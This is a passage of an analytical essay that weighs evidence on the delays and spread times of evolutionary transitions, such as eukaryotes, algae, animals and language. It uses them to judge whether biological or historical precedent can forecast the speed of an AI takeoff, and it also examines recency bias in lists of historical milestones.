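These studies looked for the remains of modern sterols. Cells make such sterols through a long series of chemical steps, and the biochemist Konrad Bloch predicted that early organisms would have used the intermediate products. In *Lost world of complex life and the late rise of the eukaryotic crown*, Brocks, Nettersheim and colleagues (2023) searched instead for the remains of those intermediates and found them in abundance in rocks from about 1.64 billion to 800 million years ago. They attribute these remains to a widespread "protosterol biota", which probably included both bacteria and early relatives of modern eukaryotes. Emily Mitchell, a Cambridge researcher who studies early animals and was not involved in the work, said in the National Geographic article *Lost world reveals new chapter in evolution of life* that the finding substantially changes how scientists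 view the molecular evidence.

The finding makes it less clear that eukaryotes were slow to spread. If eukaryotes in the broad sense produced most of these molecules, they were already common around the time of their oldest fossils, with almost no delay. *Modern* eukaryotes still became common late, but somewhat earlier than the 2017 study implied. Brocks, Nettersheim and colleagues date the spread of red algae to about 800 million years ago.

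But bacteria may have made much of the material. The molecules come from cell membranes, so they do not show that their makers could photosynthesise. Early eukaryotes might have been common as consumers while bacteria still produced nearly all the food. The 2017 claim about primary producers could therefore still be true, but the absence of modern steranes no longer shows that all kinds of eukaryotes were rare.

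### Fossil counts and genetic evidence

The number of fossil eukaryote species also stayed low and nearly flat before the Cryogenian, then climbed quickly during the Ediacaran period (635 to 539 million years ago). This pattern comes from *Quantifying the global biodiversity of Proterozoic eukaryotes* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which compiled the first and last appearances of 2,731 species in 263 rock sequences. The study used a computer program to search for the global order of events that required the least adjustment to the local records. According to *Oxygenation, Life, and the Planetary System during Earth's Middle History*, the known fossils from the middle of the Proterozoic eon represent only 30 to 40 kinds of eukaryote, many of which lasted for hundreds of millions of years.

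Preservation might exaggerate this contrast. Anderson and colleagues report that over three quarters of early eukaryote assemblages come from mudstones, where microfossils survive best if the rock contains little organic carbon. Mudstones from 1 billion years ago onwards contain unusually little of it, which would make life in that era look richer than earlier life. But fossil diversity remained low in the Tonian, which is part of the same era, so better preservation cannot easily explain why the sharp increase came only in the Ediacaran.

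The newest challenge to the idea of a billion quiet years comes from the DNA of living organisms. In *Environmental phylogenetics supports a steady diversification of crown eukaryotes*, Sandin, Cohen and colleagues (2026) built family trees from 75,975 groups of DNA sequences, many from microbes that nobody has grown in a laboratory, and dated the trees with 77 fossils. They estimate that the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes lived about 1.775 billion years ago, and they find that its descendants were already diverse nearly 800 million years before fossils show this directly.

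The result depends on which fossils are used to calibrate the molecular clock. Including one disputed red alga from India moves the estimated date of the common ancestor back to about 2.05 billion years ago. The method also relies on surviving lineages to infer extinct ones. Even if the dates are right, a group can have many lineages without being abundant. Sandin and colleagues suggest that early members of the modern groups may have lived mainly in a few habitats, such as oxygen-rich coasts. They still place the groups' ecological rise near the end of the Proterozoic.

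Their result therefore changes the account of what happened during the delay more than the estimate of how long it lasted. While bacteria remained the main producers, eukaryotes were probably splitting into new groups, eating one another and acquiring new abilities. Cohen and Kodner also conclude that eukaryotes were established in Proterozoic ecosystems, and they cite apparent predation marks on fossils about a billion years old.

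### How quickly algae rose

The change at the end of the delay looks fast. Brocks and colleagues place the rise of algae between 659 and 645 million years ago, a 14-million-year span between two glaciations in which ice may have covered almost the whole planet. If the rise took all 14 million years, it lasted about 1.4 percent as long as the billion-year delay before it.

That estimate depends on very few rocks. *Food sources for the Ediacara biota communities* traces the first unambiguous sign of productive algae to a single sample from around 650 million years ago, and finds that algae dominate the record only from about 635 million years ago. *Bisnorgammacerane traces predatory pressure and the persistent rise of algal ecosystems* cautions that one data point cannot show how widespread or lasting the change was. In the rocks analysed for that paper, cyanobacteria (photosynthetic bacteria)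 became the main producers again after the second glaciation, possibly because the surface water was too hot for algae.

Evidence from many sites suggests a longer rise. Hoshino and colleagues found that 29-carbon steranes, a marker of green algae, already dominated the steroids in Oman by about 635 million years ago, and possibly by 645 million. At three other sites from around the same time, 27-carbon steranes were still dominant. The green algal signal became dominant worldwide by 600 to 560 million years ago, which implies that it took 35 to 85 million years to spread from Oman, its first known centre. This spread shows how green algae fared against other eukaryotes rather than against bacteria, so it is only an indirect check on the 14-million-year figure. An estimate of several tens of millions of years seems safer, and would still be less than a tenth of a billion-year delay.

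Scientists also disagree about why the rise began. Brocks and colleagues propose that melting ice washed a surge of nutrients into the sea, which ended the dominance of cyanobacteria. *The effects of marine eukaryote evolution on phosphorus, carbon and oxygen cycling* argues against this because such a surge would have been temporary, whereas the change was permanent. It adds that in today's most nutrient-poor waters, eukaryotes that both photosynthesise and eat bacteria compete well with bacteria. A temporary surge could still have had permanent effects if algae, once common, changed the food web in ways that kept them common. Brocks and colleagues argue that algae made food webs shorter and more efficient, which favoured larger organisms, but this does not show that the new food webs kept algae common.

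### Animals, ants and language

Animals probably existed well before the Cambrian radiation, when many of the main animal groups first appear as fossils, but no body fossil marks their origin. In *A molecular timescale for eukaryote evolution* (2021), Strassert, Irisarri and colleagues assumed, as an input to their molecular clock, that the common ancestor of living animals lived between 833 and 635 million years ago. The younger limit comes from a fossil steroid that they consider generally uncontested evidence of animals. Brocks and colleagues likewise report sponge steroids from around the time algae rose.

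Large animals appeared between 574 and 567 million years ago, according to Tang and colleagues. If the rise began then, the delay was between 60 and 260 million years. If it began with the Cambrian, 539 million years ago, the delay was between 95 and 295 million years. The rise was uneven. Animal diversity peaked about 557 million years ago, and two waves of extinction then wiped out most of the early forms. Animals recovered quickly and, within the first 30 million years of the Cambrian, were more diverse than ever before.

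Ants are a much younger example. Robin and colleagues cite genetic estimates that ants originated 168 to 140 million years ago, although the oldest fossils are only about 100 million years old. Ants became ecologically important in the Eocene (about 56 to 34 million years ago). Today ants and termites account for about 2 percent of insect species but more than half of insect biomass.

Human language left no fossils, so its date is much less certain. Robin and colleagues reason that people probably had fairly advanced communication before modern humans spread around the world, since people everywhere can learn any language. Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp put 100,000 years between language and writing in their timeline. Robin and colleagues credit writing with the technological growth that let humans transform ecosystems, but they also say that humans have been transforming ecosystems for 10,000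 years. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so it may have accelerated the change but cannot have started it.

| Group | Origin | Delay | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eukaryotes as a whole | First certain fossils 1.7–1.5 billion years ago; common ancestor of living forms about 2–1 billion | About 1 billion years from the first fossils; much shorter if eukaryotes made most of the protosterols | Up to about 150 million years, if it covers the whole Ediacaran and Cambrian |
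| Algae | 1.7–1.4 billion years ago by the clocks that Brocks and colleagues cite | About 740 million to 1.04 billion years | 14 million years on the shortest estimate; probably several tens of millions |
| Animals | Perhaps 833–635 million years ago | About 60–295 million years | About 30–65 million years, interrupted by extinctions |
| Ants | 168–140 million years ago by genetic estimates | About 84–134 million years; 44–66 million from the oldest fossils | No good estimate |
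| Human language | About 105,000 years ago on the timeline of Gillings and colleagues; highly uncertain | About 95,000 years | About 10,000 years so far |

Algae and language show a long delay followed by a much shorter rise. The evidence for animals is ambiguous. If they originated near the younger limit and their rise began with the first large forms, the delay and the rise each lasted about 60 million years. The ant record shows a long delay but not whether a quick rise followed.

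The table also only weakly supports the idea that later transitions spread faster. Ants arose hundreds of millions of years after animals, yet their delay falls within the range for animals. After animals, the delay clearly shortens only with language, which spreads through learning rather than genes.

### Why a new kind of organism can stay marginal

Robin and colleagues explain the delays by distinguishing changes in organisms from changes in ecosystems. A major transition happens to a species or lineage, but an ecosystem changes only when the new organisms can displace established ones, create new ways of living or alter the environment on a large scale. This may take several further innovations.

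They define a facilitating transition as an innovation that is necessary for a later transformation of ecosystems but cannot cause it alone. The eukaryotic cell is their main example. All animals, plants and fungi are eukaryotes, so the Ediacaran and Cambrian transformation could not have happened without that cell. But it also needed larger genomes, sexual reproduction and bodies with specialised tissues. Other innovations, such as sense organs, may then have set off an arms race between predators and prey.

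The first version of an innovation may also bring little benefit. Robin and colleagues point out that the first animals able to learn could not have known much more than their ancestors. Early multicellular life seems to have had no great advantage over single cells either. Such organisms can survive for a long time without spreading widely before later additions make them far more competitive.

Some conditions come from outside the lineage. Robin and colleagues call these conditions catalysts. Catalysts include physical events and other organisms, such as viruses that carry genes between species. Their main physical example is oxygen. Large bodies with specialised tissues need a lot of energy, and most organisms get it by using oxygen to break down food. Oxygen first became consistently available between about 2.5 and 2 billion years ago, but only in low concentrations. It rose to near-modern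 levels between about 800 and 540 million years ago, and complex multicellular life appeared late in that interval.

Complex multicellular life arose at least six times, with different genetic mechanisms in different lineages. Several of these origins came close together, which suggests that the lineages shared an external limit. Robin and colleagues describe such transitions as "merely waiting for the right set of opportunities to arrive". Low oxygen may have been that limit, but Brocks and colleagues suggest that the rise of algae could help explain the increase in oxygen. If algae and oxygen each promoted the other, the increase in oxygen was partly a result of the transformation it helped make possible.

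A species can also become abundant without transforming its ecosystem. Robin and colleagues test for this by asking whether the world would look fundamentally different if a given group had never evolved. Hawaii had no native ants or termites, yet its ecosystems do not seem to have worked fundamentally differently from those on the mainland. Without termites, other organisms would probably have evolved to break down dead wood. Robin and colleagues therefore do not count the success of social insects as an ecosystem transformation. They also deny that insect colonies are a major transition, because they see a colony's workers as something like an organ rather than as parts of a new kind of individual. On that view, ants should not appear in a record of how slowly major transitions spread.

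This framework explains why delays can be long, but it does not predict their length. Scientists identify the missing innovations after the transformation, when they can see what the successful organisms had in common. Someone observing the first eukaryotes would not have known which innovations they lacked, or whether those would take a million years or a billion to appear.

### What a long delay implies about the rise

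One might read the delay as the early part of a single slow process. Growth that compounds at a constant rate can look negligible for a long time before it becomes obvious, so perhaps algae were spreading slowly all along. A simple calculation makes this unlikely. Let *p* be the share of ocean food production that comes from algae. If algae have a constant growth advantage *r* over bacteria, the ratio of algal to bacterial production grows exponentially:

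p/(1 − p) = C × eʳᵗ

Here *t* is time and *C* is the starting ratio. The ratio must increase by a factor of 9,801 for algae to go from 1 percent to 99 percent of production, and by a factor of 10,101 for them to go from one part in a million to 1 percent, so the two stages take almost the same time. The earlier climb therefore took about 14 million years if the visible rise took 14 million, or about 85 million if the rise took 85 million, both far less than a billion years.

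Algae therefore had little or no overall advantage over bacteria in the open ocean for most of the delay, until their abilities or their surroundings changed. The billion years they took to spread was mostly the time before that change.

The case for a slow shift still has some force if we apply it to the delay before a transformation starts. In the history of life, many important innovations had little effect until they were combined with others. Strassert and colleagues describe another example in the oceans. Diatoms and several other groups that dominate today's plankton photosynthesize in compartments descended from red algae. These groups became prominent more than a billion years after the first red algae appeared, if the disputed fossils from India are genuine. Such cases are a reason to doubt that a new ability will transform the world as soon as it exists, but they do not show that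 the transformation will be slow once it starts.

The record is also selective, because we can measure a delay only for groups that eventually became important. Robin and colleagues note that red algae also have complex bodies but have had far less ecological effect than plants, animals or fungi. A forecast of AI based on past delays therefore assumes that AI will eventually dominate.

Some early transitions may have spread quickly and left no datable evidence. Living cells created the first ecosystem, so they had no established one to displace. Robin and colleagues also suggest that DNA may have spread rapidly once it began to store genetic information, because it is much more stable than RNA. The known delays come from transitions recent enough to leave useful fossil or genetic evidence, and those transitions may not be typical.

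### The argument applied to AI

Eliot Bush, an evolutionary and computational biologist at Harvey Mudd College, applies this history to AI in *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* (Scientific American, 2023). He argues that machines able to act independently and improve their own designs would be subject to the same evolutionary laws as living things. His example is multicellular life. Low oxygen held back large organisms for most of the Earth's history, but whales and redwoods did not appear as soon as oxygen levels rose. Their ancestors first had to evolve ways for cells to stick together, communicate and control their genes, and these arose gradually.

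Bush concludes that AI is also likely to advance incrementally. He thinks it will probably become part of existing institutions rather than appear all at once as a separate robot civilisation. For example, a company might have a human owner but leave its operations and research to machines.

The essay gives good reasons to expect AI to build on what already exists, but continuous progress need not be slow. The animals of the Cambrian also built on earlier innovations, yet they diversified within a few tens of millions of years after a much longer history of marginal life. Bush's forecast is about continuity more than speed, and he gives no duration for AI. He also warns that people may need to act quickly, because the early survivors of the Cambrian radiation determined much of what animal life later became.

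Robin and colleagues are more cautious, although their account of facilitating transitions best explains the delays. They use the term "dark information" for what computers produce by processes that no organism could reproduce, such as the outputs of machine learning. They note that it has strongly affected society within a few decades and expect its effects to be large, but say it is too early to predict where it will lead. They give no date for the merger of living and non-living systems that it might help make possible.

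## The case that evolutionary history sets no speed for AI

Both forecasts apply a duration from the history of life to AI, and a sceptic can reject that step. The sceptic might accept that AI is a major transition, that the dates of earlier transitions are roughly right and that the intervals between them have shrunk, and still deny that these facts show how fast takeoff will be. On this view, the time between transitions does not determine how long each one takes to spread, geological durations have no agreed equivalent in AI, and nobody knows which year to count from.

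Even the biologists who argue that AI could become a major transition are wary of putting dates on it. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who thought they had overstated how close AI is to a dangerous form of evolution. They write that any speculation about the timescale calls for "restrained confidence", because AI development is opaque and feedback could accelerate it. They still want immediate regulation, since they think the worst outcomes are too serious to wait for certainty.

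### Identical origins, different spread times

The spacing between transitions does not determine how long each one takes to spread, as two invented histories show. In both, transitions originate in the years 0, 800, 1200, 1400 and 1500. Each interval is half the one before, so if the pattern continues, the next transition originates in 1550 and the singularity date is 1600.

In the first history, each transition spreads in a tenth of the interval before it. The transition of 800 takes 80 years, the transition of 1500 takes 10, and the transition of 1550 should take 5. In the second history, every transition takes 600 years. The transition of 1550 begins while those of 1200, 1400 and 1500 are still spreading, and it becomes dominant in 2150.

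A curve fitted to the transitions' origins is the same in both histories, so only measurements of how long the earlier transitions took to spread could distinguish them.

The time a transition takes to spread is logically independent of the interval between transitions, but some causal link might still connect them. If each transition could begin only after the previous one had become dominant, spread time could never exceed the interval, and shorter intervals would require faster spread. The fossil record doesn't fit that rule. Plastids, which Szathmáry counts as a separate transition, originated more than a billion years ago, when bacteria probably still produced most of the food in the oceans, so a new transition can evidently start while the last one is far from complete.

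### Converting geological time

A forecaster could avoid this problem by using how long past transitions took to spread instead of the spacing between them. That would require a rule for converting geological timescales into timescales for AI, since nobody expects AI to take a billion years to matter.

In a 2015 essay for Edge, an online magazine, the writer Rolf Dobelli used the pace of biological evolution to estimate how long AI would take. Human-level thinking took about two billion years to evolve from complex cells. Dobelli saw no reason why evolution in silicon should run more than 100 to 1,000 times faster, so he concluded that a truly alien, self-aware AI would need roughly a million years to evolve. He conceded that we do not know enough to say whether silicon evolution would be faster at all. The speed-up is a guess, and changing it by a factor of ten changes the estimate by the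 same factor.

The eukaryotes' delay shows how much the result depends on the choice of rule. Suppose the delay lasted 950 million years, which is within the range of the estimates above. If early eukaryotes divided once a day, that is about 3.5 × 10¹¹ generations. On the dates used earlier, eukaryotes appeared about 2.15 billion years after DNA-based life, so the delay was about 44 percent as long as the interval before it. The table applies these measures to AI, as illustrations rather than forecasts.

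| Clock | Assumption about AI | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | One year counts as one year | 950 million years |
| Accelerated evolution | 100 to 1,000 times faster, as Dobelli supposed | 950,000 to 9.5 million years |
| Generations of copies | One copy per second | About 11,000 years |
| Generations of models | One new model every six months | About 170 billion years |
| Share of the preceding interval | 44 percent of the 500 years from printing to computers | About 220 years |

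The results range from about two centuries to more than ten times the age of the universe. The two rows based on generations differ by a factor of about 16 million only because "generation" could mean a copied file or a newly trained model.

To choose between the clocks, we would need to know what caused the delay. If the eukaryotes' delay was a wait for rare mutations, generations might be a sensible unit, although the number of organisms alive at once would matter too. If it was a wait for oxygen, its length depended on the chemistry of the oceans and atmosphere, and cell divisions would be the wrong unit. Scientists have not settled which factors mattered most, so they cannot yet say which clock applies to the eukaryotes' delay, let alone what the corresponding clock for AI would be.

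Measuring the delay as a share of the preceding interval assumes that delays shrink in proportion to spacing, which is what a forecaster would need to prove. Language is one test of this assumption. In Gillings and colleagues' timeline, language arose 500 million years after nervous systems, and its delay was about 95,000 years. That is about 0.02 percent of the preceding interval, compared with 44 percent for eukaryotes. Applying the language percentage to the same 500 years between printing and computers gives a delay of about five weeks. The date when language arose is very uncertain, but no plausible correction would bring the two percentages close together.

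### Hanson's economic clock

The most developed conversion rule comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who measures time in doublings of whatever was growing before a transition. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he estimates that the hunter-gatherer population doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming population about every 900 years, and industrial output about every 15 years.

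Measured in doublings, the shortening of the eras almost disappears. The hunting era lasted about nine doublings, the farming era about seven, and the industrial era had reached ten when Hanson wrote. He added that each switch took much less time than one doubling of the older economy, with farming taking over in a few millennia and industry in a few centuries. In *Outside View of Singularity*, a blog post from the same year, he inferred that the next transition would take a few years at most.

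This rule at least links a transition's speed to something measurable, but it is imprecise. If "a few millennia" means 3,000 years and "a few centuries" means 300, the switch to farming took about 1 percent of a doubling time and the switch to industry about 33 percent. With a doubling time of 15 years, the next switch would take between two months and five years. In Bostrom's terms, that whole range counts as a moderate takeoff.

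The rule also rests on only two cases, neither of which is on the biologists' list of major transitions. Hanson includes the origin of animal brains as a possible earlier case but calls our ability to identify such cases very speculative. He leaves out writing and computers because he thinks they did not change the basic rate of growth. We cannot apply his rule to the eukaryotes because the fossil record does not supply a doubling time for life before they appeared. The history of life therefore adds little to his forecast, which draws on economic history.

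### Which year to count from

Even a perfect conversion rule would need a starting date. If the transition is a new way of storing information, it might have begun with the first electronic computers in the 1940s or with the digitisation that took off in the 1980s. If it is the arrival of machines that can use language and reason, it might have begun with large language models. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides the history of AI into five eras and splits the latest into four epochs, with boundaries at GPT-3 in 2020, ChatGPT in 2022 and OpenAI's o1 reasoning model in 2024. Any of these boundaries could be the starting date.

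Other writers think that the transition has yet to happen. Müller and colleagues write that evolvable AI "may soon emerge", in an abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. By evolvable AI they mean AI systems that copy themselves or are copied with heritable variation and so undergo selection. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), accepts that AI systems are growing more complex and reorganising how they process information, as organisms did in major transitions. But he notes that the same things happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they are not yet evidence of a major transition. He would count a new realm of intelligent life as a major transition, or a partnership between people and machines so close that it created a new kind of individual.

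The origin might also be hard to notice. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey argues that AI first appears as a tool, which could hide its gradual incorporation into a new evolutionary individual. Biologists studying the origin of eukaryotes can look back from living descendants and ask which early cells belonged to the same branch, but we don't have that hindsight with AI. There may also be no single event to find. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which examines how AI might develop beyond human level, raises the possibility that human-level AI won't cause a single transformative step.

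Choosing a later starting date for a transition can make the forecast earlier, because each origin added to the list shortens the interval from which the forecaster calculates the delay. Suppose, for illustration, that a transition's delay always lasts 44 percent of the interval between the previous origin and its own. If the transition began with computers in 1945, after an interval of 500 years, the delay ends in about 2165. If digitisation in 1985 was a separate transition, the interval before it was only 40 years and the delay ended in about 2003. If large language models, dated to 2022, were instead the next transition after computers, the interval was 77 years and the delay ends in about 2056.

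Similar choices affect forecasts based on much better data. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson estimated the probability that someone would build human-level AI by 2036. He treated the effort as a series of trials that had all failed so far. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative Priors* explains that a trial could be a calendar year, a 1 percent increase in researchers' total years of work, or a 1 percent increase in the most computing power anyone had used to develop an AI system. Counting calendar years from 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field, gave Davidson a central estimate of 4 percent. The other two definitions of a trial could raise that estimate by a factor of two to four. Moving the start to 2000 raised his high estimate from 9 to 12 percent.

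Davidson forecast an arrival date, not the speed of takeoff, but his clocks at least measured the same activity over the same few decades. The clocks in the table above differ by a factor of hundreds of millions.

### What past transitions can still contribute

History may still be useful. People often make good predictions through reference class forecasting, which Daniel Kokotajlo defines in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) as estimating an event's probability from how often similar events occurred in similar situations. He adds that people sometimes give this name to arguments that are only analogies.

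Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long predicted a rapid takeoff, thinks comparisons between AI and past transitions are analogies of this kind. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), he argued that no past situation was similar enough to AI to be a good guide, and that people tend to choose an analogy after they have decided what it should prove. He developed the objection in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) with the example of students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they said they had on earlier assignments. Their record was a good guide because each new essay resembled the old ones and the same habits caused the delay every time.

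There are only a handful of major transitions, and they differ greatly. Yudkowsky points out that almost any outcome would have a precedent. People could afterwards compare an AI system that improved itself very rapidly to the origin of life, or an acceleration of the whole world economy to the invention of farming. The precedents therefore give little help in predicting which will happen.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had never meant his projection to end the discussion, and that the real issue was how well grounded each side's concepts were. The challenge is fair, since a theory of self-improving AI also has no track record. Yudkowsky's own position partly supports it. In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), he argued that a trend becomes unreliable once its causes change. For example, human engineers produced the steady growth in computing power, so that trend need not hold when much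 faster minds do the engineering. But he thought such causal reasoning could support only loose conclusions, such as that progress should speed up, and could not give a figure for how much. Hanson was not certain of the historical pattern either, and put the chance that his series would fail to continue at between a quarter and a half.

In an interview excerpted in *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recommended choosing several reference classes and thinking further if they disagree. They disagree here, because the spacings suggest that something will happen soon while the delays suggest a long wait before it matters.

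One practical compromise is to start from history and then adjust. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes a model that uses the farming and industrial transitions to make an initial estimate of how fast the economy would grow after human-level AI, with the estimate then revised according to how hard it is to improve AI further. But if AI research feeds on itself strongly enough to cause an intelligence explosion, with progress becoming almost vertical, growth in the model is roughly hyperbolic instead. History therefore has the most influence in scenarios where AI changes the causes of growth least.

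The evolutionary record can also refute general claims without supplying a reliable average. The algae alone show that an important innovation can stay marginal for a long time and then rise quickly. This holds even if nobody can convert geological dates into a timescale for AI.

Such cases can shift probabilities too, though probably not by much. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that 80 percent of successful innovations have a rise much shorter than their delay, or that only 50 percent do. Before looking at any cases, they should give the next innovation a 65 percent chance of following the pattern. Algae and language both follow it, which raises the chance to about 72 percent. But if there is only a one in five chance that AI is similar enough for those cases to count, the estimate for AI rises only to about 66 percent. And even a rise much shorter than the delay could last decades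 if the delay lasted centuries.

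## Whether the intervals really shrink or the choice of events makes them seem to

The forecast of a near transition assumes that the intervals between past transitions really shrank. But people choose which events to list, and they know much more about recent history than about the distant past, so a list could become crowded towards the present even if important changes had always come at a steady rate. This recency objection has a precise mathematical form.

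### How selective memory produces a hyperbola

An author might list one event from 2,000 to 1,000 years ago, one from 1,000 to 500 years ago, one from 500 to 250 years ago, and so on. Each period is half as long as the one before but still gets one event. This selection produces a hyperbolic trend in three steps.

1. Let *a* be an event's age, counted back from the date of writing. The list contains *k* events for every halving of *a*.
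2. Each halving lowers the natural logarithm of *a* by about 0.69. The list therefore contains *k*/0.69, or about 1.44*k*, events for each unit of that logarithm.
3. At age *a*, one year changes the logarithm by 1/*a*. The number of events per year is therefore 1.44*k*/*a*.

With *t* as the calendar year, *a* equals now − *t*, so

rate = 1.44*k*/(now − *t*)

This is the same kind of curve Korotayev fitted, with the date of writing as the singularity date. The result does not depend on how often important events really happened, as long as there were enough to fill each period.

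The list that Kurzweil took from Modis has about the density that this explanation requires. Its 27 milestones run from 10 billion years before 2000 to five years before, a span of about 31 halvings, so it has slightly less than one milestone per halving. If a list had exactly one event per halving, the next event would come *a*/2 years after an event of age *a*. Korotayev's method assigns each rate to the start of its interval, so the rate at age *a* would be 2/*a*, with a numerator of exactly 2. Korotayev found 2.054 for the Modis list and 1.886 for Panov's.

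Schmidhuber published a series of this form and then suggested that memory might explain it. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he counted back from 2040 in human lifetimes of 80 years. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, agriculture began 128 lifetimes before, and writing 64. The later steps fall in about 1400, 1720, 1880, 1960 and 2000. Schmidhuber (2006) extended the series in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*. He expected many computers to exceed the raw computing power of a human brain in 2020, and asked whether self-improving machines might begin a runaway evolution in about 2030.

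He allowed each date an error of not much more than 10 percent, but some entries are too broad for that limit to test them. The entry for 1400 includes the Mongol Empire, European printing, the Reformation and the start of the Scientific Revolution. The Reformation began more than a century after 1400, an error of about 18 percent of the time between 1400 and 2040. With entries this broad, a compiler could find a suitable event near almost any date.

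Schmidhuber advised readers to be skeptical of his list. He was born in 1963 and wanted to see the convergence, so he might have noticed the patterns that suited him. He also suggested that people and history books may give equal space to periods that double in length the further back they go. A historian in 1525 could have noted that Columbus reached America 48 years after the arrival of European printing, and that the Reformation followed 24 years later. Continuing to halve the intervals would have put the end of history at about 1540.

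Early evolution may have been more eventful than the surviving record shows, because evidence can disappear. Mills and colleagues describe work by the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij, who found that innovations known from only one lineage were disproportionately likely to date from before the Cambrian. He also studied innovations that had evolved repeatedly and fairly recently, and found that between half and three quarters of the groups that had them contained five or fewer species. Such small groups can easily die out without leaving a recognisable trace.

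### The dispute over Kurzweil's chart

Kurzweil's best-known chart plots the time from each event to the next against the event's age, on logarithmic axes. In Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum complained that the chart stopped about 30 years before the present. He extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart.

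The writer Kevin Kelly generalised the complaint in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argued that someone like Benjamin Franklin, drawing the chart in 1800, would have concluded that the singularity was happening then. He is right if the person in 1800 chose new events with the same preference for recent ones. But if the events stay fixed and really do converge in 2029, the intervals on a chart drawn in 1800 would approach about 110 years rather than zero, because the convergence would still be more than two centuries away.

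Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He said that one cannot extend a straight line on a logarithmic time axis, and that the charts show only that acceleration has occurred. That is a fair answer to Drum, but it also means that the chart cannot be used to predict when the next transition will come. Kurzweil instead extrapolates measures such as the price-performance of computers, which do not depend on a choice of milestones.

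Korotayev defends the trend by pointing out that Modis and Panov worked independently. He also calls the correspondence between their lists "really weak" for the period from 400 million to 150,000 years ago, in which Modis lists ten milestones and Panov lists seven.

But the difference between the lists also fits the recency objection. If two lists contain different events and still give the same curve, the curve may depend more on how people spread their choices over time than on the events themselves. A defender of real acceleration can reply that both lists sample a much larger set of real events, which were becoming more frequent. Both explanations predict that the lists will agree, so their agreement doesn't show which one is right.

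The human part of Korotayev's curve is better supported, because world population also grew hyperbolically and population estimates do not depend on anyone's choice of milestones. Recency bias therefore cannot explain all of the acceleration in human history. The curve has no comparable check for the billions of years before humans.

### What the close fit can show

The R² of 0.999 comes mostly from the enormous range of the data, so it is not strong evidence for what will happen in the next few years. The intervals on Modis's list run from 6 billion years to 45 years. On a logarithmic scale, a curve that fits this overall decline will have a high R² even if it fits one part badly.

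If the rate for the last interval, from 1950 to 1995, were ten times higher or lower than Modis's dates imply, R² against the same curve would still be about 0.99. A tenfold error would matter a great deal to anyone forecasting the 2020s.

The recent intervals also imply different singularity dates. With Korotayev's numerator, the interval from 1775 to 1900 implies 2032, 1900 to 1950 implies 2003, and 1950 to 1995 implies 2042. The fitted date of 2029 is a compromise among estimates that span 39 years.

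Events scattered at random, with the same average number per halving, would also fit well, typically with an R² of about 0.97. The real lists are more regular than that. This might reflect a law of evolution, but Modis grouped neighbouring events into single milestones, which would also make the intervals more even.

Lists from earlier centuries would be a better test. Researchers could take world histories written around 1500, 1700 and 1900, select events by a fixed rule, such as using the subjects of the main chapters, and fit the same curve to each list. The singularity date should stay near 2030 for every list if the acceleration is real, but get later with the date of writing if recency bias produces it. On Korotayev's curve, comparable events around 1525 should have been about 245 years apart, far more than the 48 and 24 years in Schmidhuber's example.

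The test could cover only human history, because early authors did not know the age of the Earth. Henry Adams's two calculations of 1909 are inconclusive, because recency bias would predict a date soon after he wrote, and only one of them gave such a date.

### The intervals on the biologists' list

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's 1995 list is a useful comparison because they did not draw it up to show acceleration, but its dates are uncertain. According to Quanta Magazine's *Life's Big Leaps*, every scientist consulted for a timeline of such events stressed that the dates were approximate and disputed.

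The three earliest transitions, which produced protocells, chromosomes and the genetic code, have no separate dates, but all of them probably happened within a few hundred million years. We can place them together at 3.8 billion years ago and eukaryotes at 1.65 billion. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) dates the first firm evidence of sex to 1.2 billion years ago. Animals existed by about 635 million years ago, insect colonies by about 150 million, and language by perhaps 100,000. The table shows the resulting intervals and how other reasonable choices change them.

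| Version of the list | Intervals, in millions of years | Do they shrink at every step? |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 list with the dates above | 2,150; 450; 565; 485; 150 | No |
| 1995 list with life at 3.5 billion years ago and eukaryotes at 2.05 billion | 1,450; 850; 565; 485; 150 | Yes |
| 1995 list with multicellular life dated by red algae, at 1.05 billion | 2,150; 450; 150; 900; 150 | No |
| 2015 list, with plastids at 1.03 billion and sex as part of the origin of eukaryotes | 2,150; 620; 395; 485; 150 | No |
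| Narrow definition, without sex and language | 2,150; 1,015; 485 | Yes |
| Narrow definition with multicellular life dated by red algae | 2,150; 600; 900 | No |

The pattern can therefore appear or disappear depending on which defensible dates are used. The table also leaves out the short intervals among the earliest transitions. Including them would put some of the shortest intervals before the longest one, so the intervals would not shrink from the start in any version of the table.

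When a transition happened more than once, its date depends even more on which occurrences are counted. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate that multicellular life evolved more than 40 times, so a list could use its first appearance, the origin of animals or every known case. Plastids, the compartments that carry out photosynthesis, also have more than one origin. Mills and colleagues describe an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, whose ancestors acquired theirs from bacteria only 90 to 140 million years ago, separately from the event that gave rise to algae and plants.

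If sex and language are excluded from the list of transitions, the intervals roughly halve each time. That seems to strongly support acceleration, but the same pattern would put the next transition about 80 million years from now. The case for an imminent transition depends on including language, whose place on the list is disputed. Language followed insect colonies by 150 million years and preceded digital technology by only about 100,000 years.

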